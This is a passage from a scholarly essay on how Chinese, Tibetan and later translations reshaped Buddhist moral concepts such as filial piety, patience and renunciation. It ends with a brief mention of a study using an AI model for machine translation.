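Park's explanation is weaker where the translator's source text is unknown, because a word for a self in a Chinese scripture could have come from that source. Indian storytellers also spoke, for convenience, of people being reborn, and the Buddha often ends a tale of his past lives by identifying himself with its hero. One group of Indian schools, the Pudgalavādins, even taught that there is a "person" who is neither the same as body and mind nor different from them. Park's explanation is most convincing for passages where a surviving Indian text has no word for a self.

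The idea of a *shen*, or spirit, that outlives the body took hold in China. Huiyuan (334–416), one of the most respected monks of his time, argued that the *shen* survives death. About a century later, the official Fan Zhen attacked Buddhism by arguing that the *shen* perishes with the body. Most Indian Buddhists did not believe in the spirit whose survival was being debated.

### Parents, wives and servants

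Changes of order are usually less serious. In Pali, the word for parents is *mātāpitaro*, "mother and father." Guang (2005), in *Filial Piety in Early Buddhism*, notes that the Chinese translations always mention the father first, and suggests that this reflects the *Classic of Filial Piety*, in which no part of filial piety is greater than reverence for one's father. A simpler explanation is that the ordinary Chinese word for parents, *fumu*, means "father-mother." Anyone writing normal Chinese would use it without meaning to rank the parents, as English speakers do when they say "ladies and gentlemen."

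Guang's rule has at least one exception. A fourth-century Chinese translation includes a verse about how children would not honor their parents if people lacked generosity and kindness. The mother and the father appear in separate lines, so *fumu* would not fit, and the translator kept the mother first, as in the Pali.

That verse comes from the Śṛgālavāda (in Pali, *Sigālovāda*), a discourse on household ethics that became popular in China. A young man worships the six directions every morning because his dying father told him to. The Buddha explains that the directions stand for relationships in which each side has duties to the other. Parents are the east, teachers the south, a wife the west, and friends the north, while servants are below and monks and brahmins above.

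Punnaji (2006), in *巴利語《教授尸迦羅經》與四部漢譯之對照研究*, compares the Pali text with all four surviving Chinese versions, clause by clause. Two of these belong to the Āgamas, the Chinese collections of early discourses. The duties of children and wives differ considerably:

| Version | What a child owes parents | What a wife owes her husband |
|---|---|---|
| Pali | Support them in return; do their work; keep up the family line; be worthy of the inheritance; give alms for them after their death | Organize the work well; treat the household well; be faithful; protect the family's goods; be skillful and hardworking |
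| Attributed to An Shigao, second century | Earn a living; get up early and have the servants cook on time; not add to their worries; remember their kindness; call a doctor when they are ill | Rise to greet him; cook and clean while he is out; desire no other man and not answer back when scolded; follow his instructions and hide nothing; go to bed only when he is resting |
| Zhi Fadu, about 301 | Attend to family affairs; settle debts; heed warnings; provide for them; make them happy | Fourteen duties, including waiting for him with the door closed, speaking gently and serving clean food |
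| *Madhyama Āgama*, 390s | Increase the family's wealth; see to its affairs; give them what they want; not go against their wishes; hand over all private possessions | Thirteen duties, including loving and respecting him, speaking truthfully and supporting monks and brahmins |
| *Dīrgha Āgama*, early fifth century | Provide for them; tell them before doing anything; go along with what they do; not disobey their proper orders; continue their rightful occupation | Rise first; sit down last; speak gently; be respectful and obedient; anticipate his wishes |

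Guang writes that the four Chinese versions also contain the five duties of a child. Each version lists five duties, but they are not the same five. The Pali list doesn't mention obedience, whereas in the *Dīrgha Āgama* a good son asks his parents before acting and does as they tell him.

Confucian influence doesn't explain this well. The oldest Chinese version has nothing about obeying parents, and the clearest demands for obedience appear in the two latest. None of the four has a clause about alms for dead parents. Offerings to the dead were a central part of *xiao*, so a translator who wanted to please Confucian readers is unlikely to have cut that clause. It was more likely missing from the Indian texts the translators used. All four versions also keep the duties that parents owe their children, such as finding them a spouse.

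The wife's duties raise the same difficulty. The *Dīrgha Āgama* list, which includes obeying her husband and anticipating his wishes, could pass for Confucian advice, but it is nearly the same as a list in another Pali discourse, the *Uggaha Sutta*. There the Buddha tells girls who are about to marry to rise before their husbands, go to bed after them, do whatever needs doing, and be agreeable in conduct and pleasant in speech. Lo likewise notes in *Beneath Sensationalized Conflict* that people in Buddhist India expected obedience, devotion and service from a wife, much as people did in Confucian China. The clauses may have moved from one Indian discourse to another before any translator saw them.

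The very long lists in Zhi Fadu's version and the *Madhyama Āgama* probably have an Indian origin too. Punnaji finds that these two versions are the closest of the four. Zhi Fadu's version has fourteen duties for wives and ten for servants, and the *Madhyama Āgama* has thirteen and nine, while the Pali has five for each. Two translators working almost a century apart are unlikely to have expanded the same lists in the same way by chance.

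One change in the version attributed to An Shigao is harder to explain away. The Pali and the three other Chinese versions begin the section on marriage with what a husband owes his wife, including respect. This order makes sense because the young man is the one worshipping, and he should learn what he owes in each direction. The version attributed to An Shigao keeps this order for the other five directions, but for the west, which covers marriage, it begins with the wife's service to her husband and puts his duties to her, including respect and jewelry, second. All of his duties are still there, but a reader would naturally take the passage to be mainly about hers.

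The versions differ on what a master owes his servants. In the Pali, he owes them work suited to their strength, food and wages, care in illness, a share of special treats, and time off. The three older Chinese versions mention food with clothing or drink, but not wages. The *Dīrgha Āgama* includes timely rewards for their work. The version attributed to An Shigao forbids a master to beat servants without cause or take their private property. Its readers could infer that a servant has a claim to protection, but they could not infer a claim to pay. In return, servants in the Pali must take only what their master gives them and speak well of him. In the version attributed to An Shigao, they must also keep quiet about his faults.

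Some reordering has no apparent moral purpose. The *Madhyama Āgama* puts servants in the north and friends below, the reverse of the Pali. A Chinese translator would be unlikely to demote friends in this way, so this change too probably came from the source.

### Did translators invent Buddhist filial piety?

Hajime Nakamura thought that Buddhists in China had to teach filial piety (*xiao*) because it was the most important Confucian virtue. He believed the original Sanskrit texts had no term corresponding to *xiao* and concluded, in a passage Guang quotes, that "the translators must have added this term." He accepted that the early scriptures teach a similar virtue, but only as one among many. Kenneth Ch'en and Ryōshū Michihata also treated filial piety as a special feature of Chinese Buddhism.

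Nakamura's point about vocabulary is too strong, at least if it extends to Pali. One of the verses he cites, *Dhammapada* 332, praises *matteyyatā* and *petteyyatā*, devotion to one's mother and devotion to one's father. Chinese expresses both in one word, but translators often face this kind of difference.

The best evidence against the broader claim comes from Indian sources that Chinese translators could not have influenced. Gregory Schopen studied inscriptions recording religious gifts that donors made for the benefit of their parents. Many of the donors were monks, and some were teachers and specialists in scripture. John Strong pointed to popular stories such as that of Sāma, a young man who looks after his blind parents in the forest until a king out hunting shoots him by mistake. Painters depicted it in Cave 10 at Ajanta in western India.

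Strong regarded such stories as a compromise with the ethics of the brahmins, and Schopen found no very definite support for the practice in early texts. Guang thinks both overlooked important passages. He mainly uses the Pali canon, to avoid relying on translations that may have been altered. In one discourse, the Buddha says that a person could carry his mother on one shoulder and his father on the other for a hundred years and still not repay them. In others, he compares parents to Brahmā, the highest of the gods, and counts killing either parent among the five gravest deeds. Whether or not this teaching began as a compromise, it was in the Indian scriptures before anyone translated them into Chinese.

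The discourse about carrying one's parents also differs in emphasis between versions. In the Pali, the Buddha adds that children can repay their parents by leading them to faith, virtue, generosity and wisdom. The version in the *Ekottara Āgama*, another Chinese collection, ends before this point and extends the hundred years to a thousand or ten thousand. This leaves readers with an enormous debt and no way to repay it, which is closer to the Confucian idea. But the hopeful ending was available in Chinese by the early eighth century, in the monastic rules translated by Yijing. It is unclear whether a translator removed it from the earlier text or worked from a source that lacked it.

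*Xiao* is still not a good translation of *gaurava*. Guang's passages show that Indian Buddhists taught devotion to parents, but they don't show that every use of *xiao* in a Chinese scripture reflects that teaching. Nakamura was right about the passages in the *Perfection of Wisdom*, though not about the scriptures as a whole.

A text in which filial piety conflicts with something else is a better test of whether translators gave it its Confucian rank. One such text is the Dhānañjāni discourse, in which the Buddha's disciple Śāriputra questions a brahmin about the man in hell who pleads that he did evil for his parents' sake. In the Pali, Śāriputra asks whether this plea could free the man, or whether his parents could free him by pleading on his behalf. The brahmin answers that the wardens would throw him into hell even as he cried out. In the Chinese version, only the man pleads, and the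 answer is simply no.

A Confucian might well have objected to the brahmin's answer. In the *Analects*, when a governor is proud of a man for reporting his father's theft of a sheep, Confucius replies that fathers and sons where he comes from cover up for each other. Gautama Saṅghadeva, who translated the *Madhyama Āgama*, still left the brahmin's answer unchanged. Filial piety therefore did not override the law of karma in at least one carefully translated text, although Saṅghadeva worked two centuries after Lokakṣema, so his choice isn't evidence of what the earliest translators would have done. In the later article, Guang describes filial piety as the chief good deed in Buddhist moral teaching, but not its foundation, as it is in Confucianism.

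Buddhists in China could still make filial piety more prominent by choosing what to translate and what to write. Kang Senghui's *Scripture on the Collection of the Six Perfections*, compiled in 251, uses the word *xiao* 54 times. Chinese Buddhists singled out the scriptures on filial piety for preaching and also composed new ones. The twelve divisions of Buddhist scripture are genres, such as verses and stories of past lives, but Sun Chuo claimed that four of them were devoted to filial piety. Someone who mostly heard sermons on filial piety could easily have believed him, even if every sermon had quoted an accurate translation.

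### What the lost originals leave uncertain

We can attribute a change to a translator only if we know roughly what he was translating. For the *Perfection of Wisdom*, some Sanskrit fragments survive from about the third century, but the complete manuscripts are many centuries later than Lokakṣema, who may have worked from a text in Gandhari. Zhi Qian's version agrees with Lokakṣema's, but it isn't independent evidence because Zhi Qian seems to have revised Lokakṣema's Chinese. Kumārajīva's version is more useful, since he worked from an Indian text more than two centuries later and his translation is close to the surviving Sanskrit. Lokakṣema's copy could have differed from the Sanskrit in all these places, but it is much more likely that he chose *xiao* himself.

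The translation history of the Śṛgālavāda is less certain. Sengyou's early sixth-century catalog lists the oldest version without a translator, and only later catalogs attribute it to An Shigao. Punnaji cannot tell whether its source was in Gandhari, Sanskrit, Pali or another language. In Pali the young man is named Siṅgāla, "jackal," but three of the Chinese versions call him Shansheng, "well born," perhaps because their translators read or heard a similar word meaning "graceful."

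The safest conclusion is therefore that *xiao* (filial piety) in the *Perfection of Wisdom* applies to different cases from *gaurava* and supports different inferences, although it still moves a reader to honor the Buddha's teaching. The rank of filial piety varied between texts. It became the basis of the whole path in the *Nāgasena Bhikṣu Sūtra* but remained subordinate to karma in the Dhānañjāni discourse. A Chinese Buddhist could have found scriptural support for either view of how much he owed his parents.

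## Disputes over method: matched concepts, retranslation and fixed vocabularies

A later translator could restore "respect" where Lokakṣema had written *xiao*, but many historians have suspected a more general fault in how Chinese Buddhists first took in Indian ideas. They usually call it *geyi*, "matching concepts" or "matching the meaning," but disagree about what it was.

### Geyi and Daoist vocabulary

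According to the textbook account, the early translators lacked words for Buddhist ideas and borrowed the closest ones from Chinese philosophy, mainly from Daoism, the tradition of the *Laozi* and the *Zhuangzi*. Readers confused emptiness, the Buddhist teaching that nothing exists independently of other things, with the "non-being" that Daoist thinkers were already debating. After a few centuries, translators replaced many of the borrowed terms with more neutral ones. Study Buddhism repeats this account and uses it to warn Western translators against using terms from Western philosophy and theology.

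Victor Mair, a scholar of Chinese literature, argued in *What Is Geyi, After All?* (2010) that geyi was a way of explaining numbered lists to students, not a translation method, and that a few teachers tried it in the fourth century and soon gave it up. The main source is the biography of one of these teachers, Zhu Faya, in a sixth-century collection of monks' lives, and it doesn't describe anyone translating. Zhu Faya's students knew the Chinese classics but little about Buddhism, so he and a colleague matched the "numerical categories" of the scriptures with non-Buddhist writings to provide examples. An early commentator on another work explains "numerical categories" as lists such as the four truths and the five aggregates, the components that make up a person.

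Some years earlier, Ito (1996), in *The Formation of Chinese Buddhism and "Matching the Meaning" (geyi)*, had defended a much broader sense of geyi. Ito points out that no surviving text matches the particular lists the commentator names, and infers that geyi covered more than lists. This is weak evidence, because a classroom method that went out of use within a generation or two would leave few written examples. Ito also describes applying the term to translation as a "new idea" of the modern historian Ren Jiyu. Ito approves of the idea, but its late date fits Mair's view better.

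In one numbered pairing that survives, Chinese writers equated the five precepts for Buddhist laypeople with the five Confucian virtues. In the sixth century, the official Yan Zhitui paired not killing with benevolence, not stealing with righteousness, avoiding sexual misconduct with propriety, not drinking with wisdom, and not lying with trustworthiness. The fit is loose, since benevolence involves much more than not killing, and someone whose family rituals call for wine would hardly think wisdom implies sobriety. But the pairing encouraged students to take each precept as seriously as a virtue they already respected, which changed what they inferred from the precepts even though the translation stayed the same.

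Ito is mainly interested in interpretations of Buddhism through the Daoist idea of a single source from which everything comes and to which it returns, and calls any such interpretation *geyi*. The chief example is Dao'an (312–385), a learned monk whom many scholars credit with ending *geyi* because he said it had often departed from Buddhist principles. Yet in a preface to a scripture on mindful breathing, Dao'an wrote that the meditator "diminishes it and diminishes it again, thereby reaching non-action," which comes almost word for word from the *Laozi*. He also let his pupil Huiyuan keep using non-Buddhist books after Huiyuan used an example from the *Zhuangzi* to clear up an audience's confusion.

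Ito concludes that such readings distorted Buddhism, but this conclusion depends on a strict definition, under which genuine Buddhism denies that things have any ultimate source. The definition excludes the teaching that all beings have the nature of a Buddha within them, which has its own Indian scriptures, so by Ito's standard some Indian Buddhists distorted Buddhism too.

The wider claim of Daoist influence is partly right. Early translators used words with Daoist associations, such as *wuwei*, "non-action," for nirvana. One of them translated *yoga* in a title as *dao*, "the Way." But *dao* was also an ordinary word for a road or a method, and Ito says only that this would be a case of geyi if the translator had the Daoist sense in mind. Readers also differed in how much Daoist language they used. Kang Senghui, whose family came from Central Asia, used few Daoist expressions in an earlier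 preface to the scripture on breathing. Daoism shaped how many educated Chinese understood Buddhism, but there is no good evidence that translators matched terms by a method called geyi. For moral words, Confucian vocabulary probably mattered more than Daoist vocabulary.

Buddhists who used a Daoist word didn't always adopt Daoist conduct. According to Ito, some Buddhists of the time praised "non-action" and neglected their practice. Dao'an used the same word but insisted on meditation and monastic discipline.

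### Dao'an's five losses and three difficulties

Dao'an could not read Sanskrit, so he compared different Chinese versions of the same scripture and questioned people who knew the original. In 382, in a preface to a partial translation of a Perfection of Wisdom scripture, he described five ways of losing the original, quoted in full in *Early Chinese buddhist translators on translation* (Harbsmeier, 2015). Translators reverse the word order to suit Chinese grammar, and they polish plain texts because Chinese readers like elegance. They cut repetitions where the Indian texts make a point three or four times. They also drop explanatory passages, sometimes hundreds of words long, that restate the main text, and they drop the recaps of a finished topic that come before the next one.

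None of the five concerns the choice of a word such as *xiao*, but omissions can matter morally even when every moral word is right. Indian discourses often describe a monk who fills each direction in turn with kindness, then repeat the whole description for compassion, gladness and equanimity. A translator who gives it once and adds "likewise for the other three" loses no information, but a monk who recites the shortened text loses the exercise of spending as long on compassion as on kindness.

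It is unclear whether Dao'an wanted translators to avoid all five losses. An anonymous note written two years later reports that his circle allowed the translator Zhu Fonian these five departures and no others, which makes them sound like permissions. *Enthält Tao-an's Vorwort in CSTCC 8,1 wirklich „Leitsätze für die Übersetzer?* (1980), a German article whose title asks whether the preface really contains principles for translators, is skeptical. It argues that the anonymous writer doesn't expressly cite any rules and says only that the team treated the original as Dao'an had on the earlier occasion. At least the first loss must have been permitted in practice, since Chinese in Sanskrit word order would have been nearly unreadable.

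The three difficulties are about people more than texts. First, the scriptures come from an age with different customs, and translators have to adapt them to the present. Second, sages and ordinary people are far apart, so it is hard to convey subtle, thousand-year-old teachings to a modern public. Third, the five hundred enlightened disciples who first assembled the scriptures anxiously checked one another's work, whereas unenlightened people now cut the texts to fit their own ideas and hardly worry about it.

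Dao'an therefore recognized that an accurate text could still be of little use to its readers, but his only remedy was caution, which made the Chinese plainer and more repetitive than educated readers liked. By comparing translations, he could tell that something was wrong when two disagreed, but not which one to trust. According to Sengrui, a younger monk, Dao'an would stop writing and, with a long sigh, leave the choice of words to Maitreya, the future Buddha.

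Ito doubts that readers could have learned to distinguish Buddhism from Daoism from Dao'an's prefaces, even if Dao'an understood the difference. This is a fair objection to the preface on breathing. But Dao'an probably wrote that preface decades before 382, so it is weak evidence of how he read scriptures after drawing up his list.

### Kumārajīva's readable retranslations

Kumārajīva (344–413) knew Sanskrit well. He came to the capital, Chang'an, in his fifties and retranslated several scriptures that Chinese Buddhists already knew. He explained the text aloud to an assembly of monks, compared existing versions, and let Chinese disciples help with the wording. His biographer gives an example involving Sengrui, one of these disciples. An older version of the *Lotus Sutra* said that "gods see humans, humans see gods." Kumārajīva thought this had the right meaning but was too literal. Sengrui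 suggested saying that humans and gods meet and can see each other, and Kumārajīva gladly accepted.

Kumārajīva also clarified sentences that Chinese grammar made ambiguous. *Between translation and interpretation* (Takasaki, 2008) compares two versions of the opening of the *Lotus Sutra*, where the Buddha is staying on a mountain with a large company of monks. In Sanskrit, case endings connect the monks' number and qualities to the word for the company. The earlier Chinese translator kept all the details, but the number could be read as the start of a separate sentence. Kumārajīva moved the number into the main phrase and began a new sentence with "All of them are," which later translators adopted as a standard formula. His version has 12,000 monks where the surviving Sanskrit has 1,200. Takasaki calls this careless, though Kumārajīva's copy may have had a different number.

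Retranslation could also correct moral words, as it did with *xiao*. But a translator who aims for readability tends to keep familiar expressions, and some of these are too narrow. Kumārajīva's *Diamond Sutra* renders *kṣānti* (patience) as *renru*, "bearing humiliation," as earlier translators had. The phrase suits that scripture's story of a sage who feels no anger when a king has him cut to pieces. But *kṣānti* also covers enduring hunger and cold, and calmly accepting a teaching that others find frightening, while a reader of *renru* would think first of how to respond to an insult.

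Kumārajīva said that putting Sanskrit into Chinese lost its literary beauty, and compared the result to feeding someone rice that another person had already chewed. His critics worried instead that his team had made the texts too beautiful. Huiyuan, who organized translations without knowing Sanskrit, thought both sides had a point, because many readers doubt a polished translation of a plain text and few enjoy a plain translation of a polished one.

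According to Study Buddhism, the most popular Chinese translations were elegant ones such as Kumārajīva's, not the most literal. Popularity matters because a corrected word can only change the understanding of people who read it.

Kumārajīva could also correct misunderstandings directly by answering questions. He replied at length when Huiyuan, who believed that a spirit survives death, wrote to him about the nature of a Buddha's body. Ito accepts that Kumārajīva's disciples understood the scriptures much better than earlier readers had, but finds that Sengzhao, the disciple with the highest reputation for understanding emptiness, still explained it in the language of the *Laozi* and *Zhuangzi*. Sengrui, after thinking about Kumārajīva's terms, felt that he had not quite grasped them and blamed the lack of suitable Chinese words. Better translations and a good teacher reduced the misunderstanding,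 but the disciples could still draw only on their Chinese education to interpret what they learned.

### Xuanzang and the words to leave alone

Xuanzang returned from India in 645 after some sixteen years of travel and retranslated several of the same works, including the Perfection of Wisdom scriptures. A eulogy, probably by his student Bianji, praises him for following the text without embellishment and attacks Kumārajīva's disciples for adding to and subtracting from the Buddha's meaning. Deeg, in *Buddhist ideas on Sanskrit-Chinese translation*, suggests that Bianji wanted to discredit the popular versions and recommend his master's forthcoming ones. The eulogy is therefore poor evidence about Kumārajīva's accuracy. Although it praises unembellished translation, it is itself full of quotations and allusions from the Chinese classics.

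Xuanzang was a stricter translator than Kumārajīva, though Harbsmeier considers him freer than Yijing, the other great Chinese traveler who knew Sanskrit. In his huge collection of Perfection of Wisdom texts, Xuanzang usually translated the virtue of patience as *anren*, "calm forbearance," which includes forbearance toward hunger and hard doctrines as well as insults. This term was more accurate, but it replaced a phrase that people had recited for centuries.

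Later writers also credit Xuanzang with a list of five kinds of word that translators should leave untranslated, spelling out the Indian sounds in Chinese characters. Braarvig (2018), in *The Imprint of Buddhist Sanskrit on Chinese and Tibetan*, gives the list with its examples:

| Kind of word | Example |
|---|---|
| Belongs to esoteric teachings | *dhāraṇī*, an incantation |
| Has several meanings | *bhagavat*, a title of the Buddha with six meanings |
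| Names something not found in China | the *jambu* tree |
| Already familiar in its Indian form | a term for awakening |
| Inspires more respect untranslated | *prajñā*, the wisdom that leads to awakening |

The second rule prevents a translator from choosing one sense of a word and losing the rest. The fifth preserves the respect a word inspires. *Prajñā* sounded weighty, whereas *zhihui*, the usual Chinese word for wisdom, seemed "lighter and shallower." A similar problem arose when some translators rendered the Buddha's name Śākyamuni as *nengren*, "able and benevolent." *Ren*, benevolence, was a central Confucian virtue, so even when meant as a compliment, the name invited readers to judge the Buddha as a Confucian sage. According to the list, it placed him below Confucius and the Duke of Zhou, the statesman whom Confucius admired.

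The drawback of leaving a word untranslated is that readers can't understand it without help. Someone who meets *bore*, the Chinese transliteration of *prajñā*, can't mistake it for ordinary cleverness, but needs a teacher or a commentary to learn what it means. An untranslated word can also change meaning while its sound stays the same. Chinese Buddhists borrowed *saṅgha*, the community of monks and nuns, as *seng*, but Takasaki notes that *seng* soon came to mean an individual monk.

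Translators took the other course with *dharma*, and this caused a different confusion. They settled on *fa*, which means a rule that people should follow, and used it even where *dharma* had another sense. *Fa* works for the Buddha's *dharma*, his teaching. But in the statement that all *dharmas* are without a self, the word means phenomena of every kind, including stones and toothaches, and a Chinese reader had to learn that *fa* here did not mean rules. By the list's second principle, *dharma* was a good candidate to leave untranslated, but by Xuanzang's time Chinese Buddhists had been saying *fa* for centuries.

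Even the strict method left room for additions. Harbsmeier quotes a thirteenth-century history that describes a team of nine, including a stylist who added the finishing touches. Its example is a phrase about passing beyond all suffering and distress in the Chinese *Heart Sutra* credited to Xuanzang. According to the history, the phrase was not in the Sanskrit. It may be the most important line in the scripture for a worshipper who recites it in times of trouble.

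### The Tibetan court's fixed vocabulary

In a decree of 814, Tride Songtsen, the king behind the Tibetan reform, complained that earlier translators had coined terms that agreed with neither the scriptures nor the principles of grammar. To replace them, his scholars divided difficult words into parts, considered how Indian authorities explained each one, and chose a Tibetan equivalent. The *sGra sbyor bam po gnyis pa*, or "Two Volume Lexicon," records their reasons for several hundred terms. Its companion, the *Mahāvyutpatti*, is a Sanskrit–Tibetan glossary of over 9,500 terms, according to Samye Institute's *Tibetan Translation History and Methodology*. Any school of translators that needed a new term had to submit it to the court, with reasons, for approval.

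The rules themselves were fairly flexible. *Tibetan Translation Key* compares the decree with an earlier version, which Tsetan dates to 783 from fragments found at Tabo monastery in northern India. The earlier decree told translators to keep the Indian word order. The later one let them change it within a stanza if this made the Tibetan clearer. Tsetan's example is a verse of the *Lotus Sutra* about the company to avoid. In an old translation, the instruction not to associate with the king's men comes in the second line, and the outcastes, boxers and non-Buddhists come after it. The later translation names all these people first and ends with the verb, as Tibetan sentences normally do, so the prohibition clearly applies to everyone on the list.

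Indian Buddhists explained *arhat*, the title of a person who has attained liberation, in two ways: as "worthy of veneration" and as "one who has destroyed the enemy," the enemy being vices such as greed and hatred. The compiler of a Chinese glossary of 517 listed similar explanations without choosing one. The Tibetan scholars chose "one who has destroyed the enemy" and fixed the translation as *dgra bcom pa*, "enemy destroyer." Modern linguists prefer "worthy of veneration," because *arhat* comes from a verb meaning "to deserve." The Tibetan term therefore preserves an explanation that Indian Buddhists taught, but not the word's original sense. It also describes what an arhat has achieved but omits that other people ought to honor him.

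A standard vocabulary sometimes gave one word more than one equivalent. According to Tsetan, *anuśaya*, an unwholesome tendency that lies dormant in the mind, has two, one meaning "subtle increaser" and the other "dormant," depending on the school of thought under discussion. Tibetan translators also used two words for *kuśala*, *dge ba* for its moral sense and *mkhas pa* for skill, as in a Buddha's skill in teaching. They translated *puṇya*, merit, as *bsod nams*, which kept it distinct from *kuśala*. But readers could not tell from the Tibetan words that goodness and skill shared a single Indian term.

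Some rules added a distinction of respect between speakers. Tibetan has honorific and ordinary verbs for speaking, and the decree required honorific language for the Buddha and lower levels for others. A Tibetan reader could tell from the verb alone how much respect a speaker deserved.

The main drawback was that few people could follow the translations. Braarvig thinks that the new terms must have seemed foreign and strange to the average Tibetan. Study Buddhism adds that the translations reproduced so much Sanskrit word order that uneducated people could not understand them when read aloud. But nearly a fifth of the population lived in monasteries and nunneries, and most of them learned the scriptural language as they learned to read. Other people recited mantras or walked around sacred monuments, which required no knowledge of the vocabulary.

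Educated Tibetan monks and nuns learned the terms fixed by the reform together with the explanations and practices that gave them a use, and over the centuries many of the terms passed into general speech. It is therefore hard to say how much the glossary would have achieved without the monasteries. Braarvig also attributes the success to Tibetan having few religious or philosophical terms of its own that could interfere. This is probably exaggerated, since *chos*, the word for *dharma*, seems to have meant custom or ritual before the Buddhists adopted it. But Tibetan translators did not have to contend with an earlier authority like Confucius or with readers attached to an older vocabulary.

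Translators into English work without a court or a network of monastic schools. Study Buddhism wants them to replace "virtue" and "sin," which it considers misleadingly Christian, with "constructive behavior" and "negative potential," but it admits that there may never be a king to decree such choices.

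## What changes when a text is translated again and again

The Tibetan court controlled a single step, from Sanskrit into Tibetan. Longer chains of translation had no such control, and two in Buddhist history had very different results.

### From the Buddha to Saint Josaphat

Medieval Christians honored Saint Josaphat, an Indian prince. In the legend, astrologers predict that he will become a Christian, so his father, a king who persecutes Christians, shuts him in a palace. The hermit Barlaam still reaches and converts him, and Josaphat later gives up the throne to live in the desert. His name goes back to *bodhisattva*, the term for someone on the way to becoming a Buddha. The word became *Bodisav* in Middle Persian and *Būdhasaf* in Arabic. One extra dot turns an Arabic *b* into a *y*, which explains the Georgian *Iodasaph* and then the Greek *Ioasaph*.

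The story has no single known Indian source, but it shares episodes with several lives of the Buddha. In these, a prince whose father has hidden all suffering from him sees an old man, a sick man and a corpse. He realizes that everyone will age, die and be born again, and he leaves his palace and family to look for a way to escape this cycle. Rebirth in heaven would not free him, because in Buddhism even gods eventually die and are reborn.

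Manichaeans probably wrote the next version, in Middle Persian, which is now lost. They followed the third-century prophet Mani and believed that the soul is light trapped in matter. Their most committed members gave up property, meat and sex to help release it. Manichaeans may have explained the prince's choice in the same way, but this is a guess, because only fragments of the story survive from Manichaean Central Asia. Arabic versions followed from about the eighth century. According to the Association for Iranian Studies, aristocratic Buddhist families such as the Barmakids had the money and influence to hire translators.

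In Arabic, the prince no longer reaches his conclusion alone. Two Arabic works printed in the nineteenth century contain a version from the Ismailis, a branch of Shia Islam, and Seminar's *The Byzantine life of the Buddha* notes that both add a hermit who teaches the prince. This hermit, Bilawhar, makes a case for renunciation that no longer depends on rebirth. He argues that the pleasures of this world are brief, while God's reward in the next lasts. In one of his parables, a man hanging over a pit forgets the danger because he has found a little honey, while two mice gnaw through the branch he is holding.

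A Georgian writer of about the tenth century made the prince a Christian who gives up his kingdom for Christ and the kingdom of heaven. GEDSH's *Barlaam and Josaphat*, an article in an encyclopedia of Syriac culture, reports that scholars now credit the Greek version to Euthymius, a monk of Mount Athos who died in 1028 and worked from the Georgian. In the Greek, Barlaam gives another reason for renunciation, explaining that when the persecutions ended, men became monks so that they could still be martyrs in intention. The Greek version also turns the *Apology of Aristides*, an early defense of Christianity, into a character's speech. A Latin translation of the late 1040s brought these changes to western Europe, where writers of the Reformation period retold the story to defend monastic life.

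Not everyone accepts this order. *Barlaam and Joasaph*, another encyclopedia article, reports that Franz Dölger argued in 1953 that the eighth-century theologian John of Damascus wrote the Greek version, as tradition holds. In Dölger's reconstruction, the Middle Persian version led to a possible Syriac one, and the Arabic and Greek versions descended separately from that. The hermit appears in both branches, so on this account he entered the story before any Muslim told it. According to GEDSH, however, a Syriac version apparently never existed.

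On either account, the prince still gives up a throne after learning about old age, illness and death. In every surviving version, renunciation applies to the same conduct and outranks a son's duty to his father and his kingdom. But the inferences changed, since the future Buddha gives up even the hope of heaven, whereas Josaphat gives up one kingdom to gain a better one. Little in the plot is specifically Buddhist, so each religion could keep it and supply its own reason for the renunciation. The versions were mostly deliberate adaptations, so they are weak evidence about chains in which every translator tries to be faithful.

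Like Lokakṣema's readers, later audiences could not see the change. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Barlaam and Iosaph*, the Greek text was translated back into Arabic in the thirteenth century, and from Arabic into Ethiopic in the sixteenth. One manuscript of Marco Polo's travels contains a note on how much the Buddha's life resembles Josaphat's, but European scholars established the connection only in 1859–1860.

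### A Sanskrit scripture that may come from Chinese

Jan Nattier argued in *The Heart Sūtra: A Chinese Apocryphal Text?* (1992) that the Sanskrit version of the *Heart Sutra*, a one-page summary of the Perfection of Wisdom, is a back-translation from Chinese. Scholars had generally assumed that the Chinese versions were translations from Sanskrit.

The middle of the *Heart Sutra*, with its famous statement that form is emptiness, also appears in a much longer scripture, the *Perfection of Wisdom in Twenty-Five Thousand Lines*. Both works exist in Sanskrit and in Chinese, so Nattier could compare four texts. In Chinese, the passage in the *Heart Sutra* is almost word for word the same as in Kumārajīva's translation of the longer work. In Sanskrit, the two passages make the same points in the same order but use different words:

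| Longer scripture, Sanskrit | *Heart Sutra*, Sanskrit | Chinese, in both |
|---|---|---|
| *nānyad rūpam anyā śūnyatā*, "form is not one thing and emptiness another" | *rūpān na pṛthak śūnyatā*, "emptiness is not separate from form" | *se bu yi kong* |
| *notpadyate na nirudhyate*, "does not arise, does not cease" | *anutpannā aniruddhā*, "unarisen, unceased" | *bu sheng bu mie* |

A copyist working from the longer Sanskrit scripture would have had little reason to replace so many expressions with synonyms, but a translator working from Chinese would have had to choose the Sanskrit words afresh, since *bu sheng* could correspond to either a verb or an adjective. Nattier concluded that a Chinese Buddhist took the passage from Kumārajīva's translation and added an introduction and a closing mantra, and that another person, possibly Xuanzang, then translated the result into Sanskrit.

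Most of the mismatches make no difference to a reader's conduct, but one might. Kumārajīva often used *wusuode*, literally "nothing obtained," to translate a Sanskrit term for not grasping at things, an attitude a meditator can practice. The Sanskrit *Heart Sutra* has *aprāptitvāt*, "because there is no attainment," which sounds like a statement about reality. In 2014 Matthew Orsborn argued that someone translating the Chinese back into Sanskrit had taken it too literally.

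Several scholars rejected Nattier's theory. Fumimasa Fukui held that the *Heart Sutra* was originally a text for recitation, like a spell, which would explain why its short version lacks the usual opening of an Indian scripture. Dan Lusthaus argued in 2003 that comments by Kuiji and Wŏnch'ŭk, two seventh-century scholars from Xuanzang's circle, point to other versions of the text, perhaps including a Sanskrit one. These replies address the sutra's form and date more than the comparison of wording. An Indian author could possibly have paraphrased the longer scripture, and a Chinese translator could then have borrowed Kumārajīva's familiar phrases for the same passage, but this requires two explanations where Nattier's theory requires one. The phrase about passing beyond all suffering fits her theory less well, because it is in the Chinese but not the Sanskrit. If she is right, the back-translator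 must have dropped it or used a Chinese copy without it.

If Nattier is right, an English translation of the Sanskrit *Heart Sutra* is the last in a chain of translations from Sanskrit to Chinese, back to Sanskrit, and then to English. Anyone who corrects the Chinese text against the Sanskrit would then be using a translation to correct its original.

### One translation by machine

Machine translation lets researchers study the same translation step across thousands of texts. In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) used Claude Sonnet to translate about 50,000 English Reddit and Twitter posts into Polish for around $200. Human annotators had already labeled the English posts using moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

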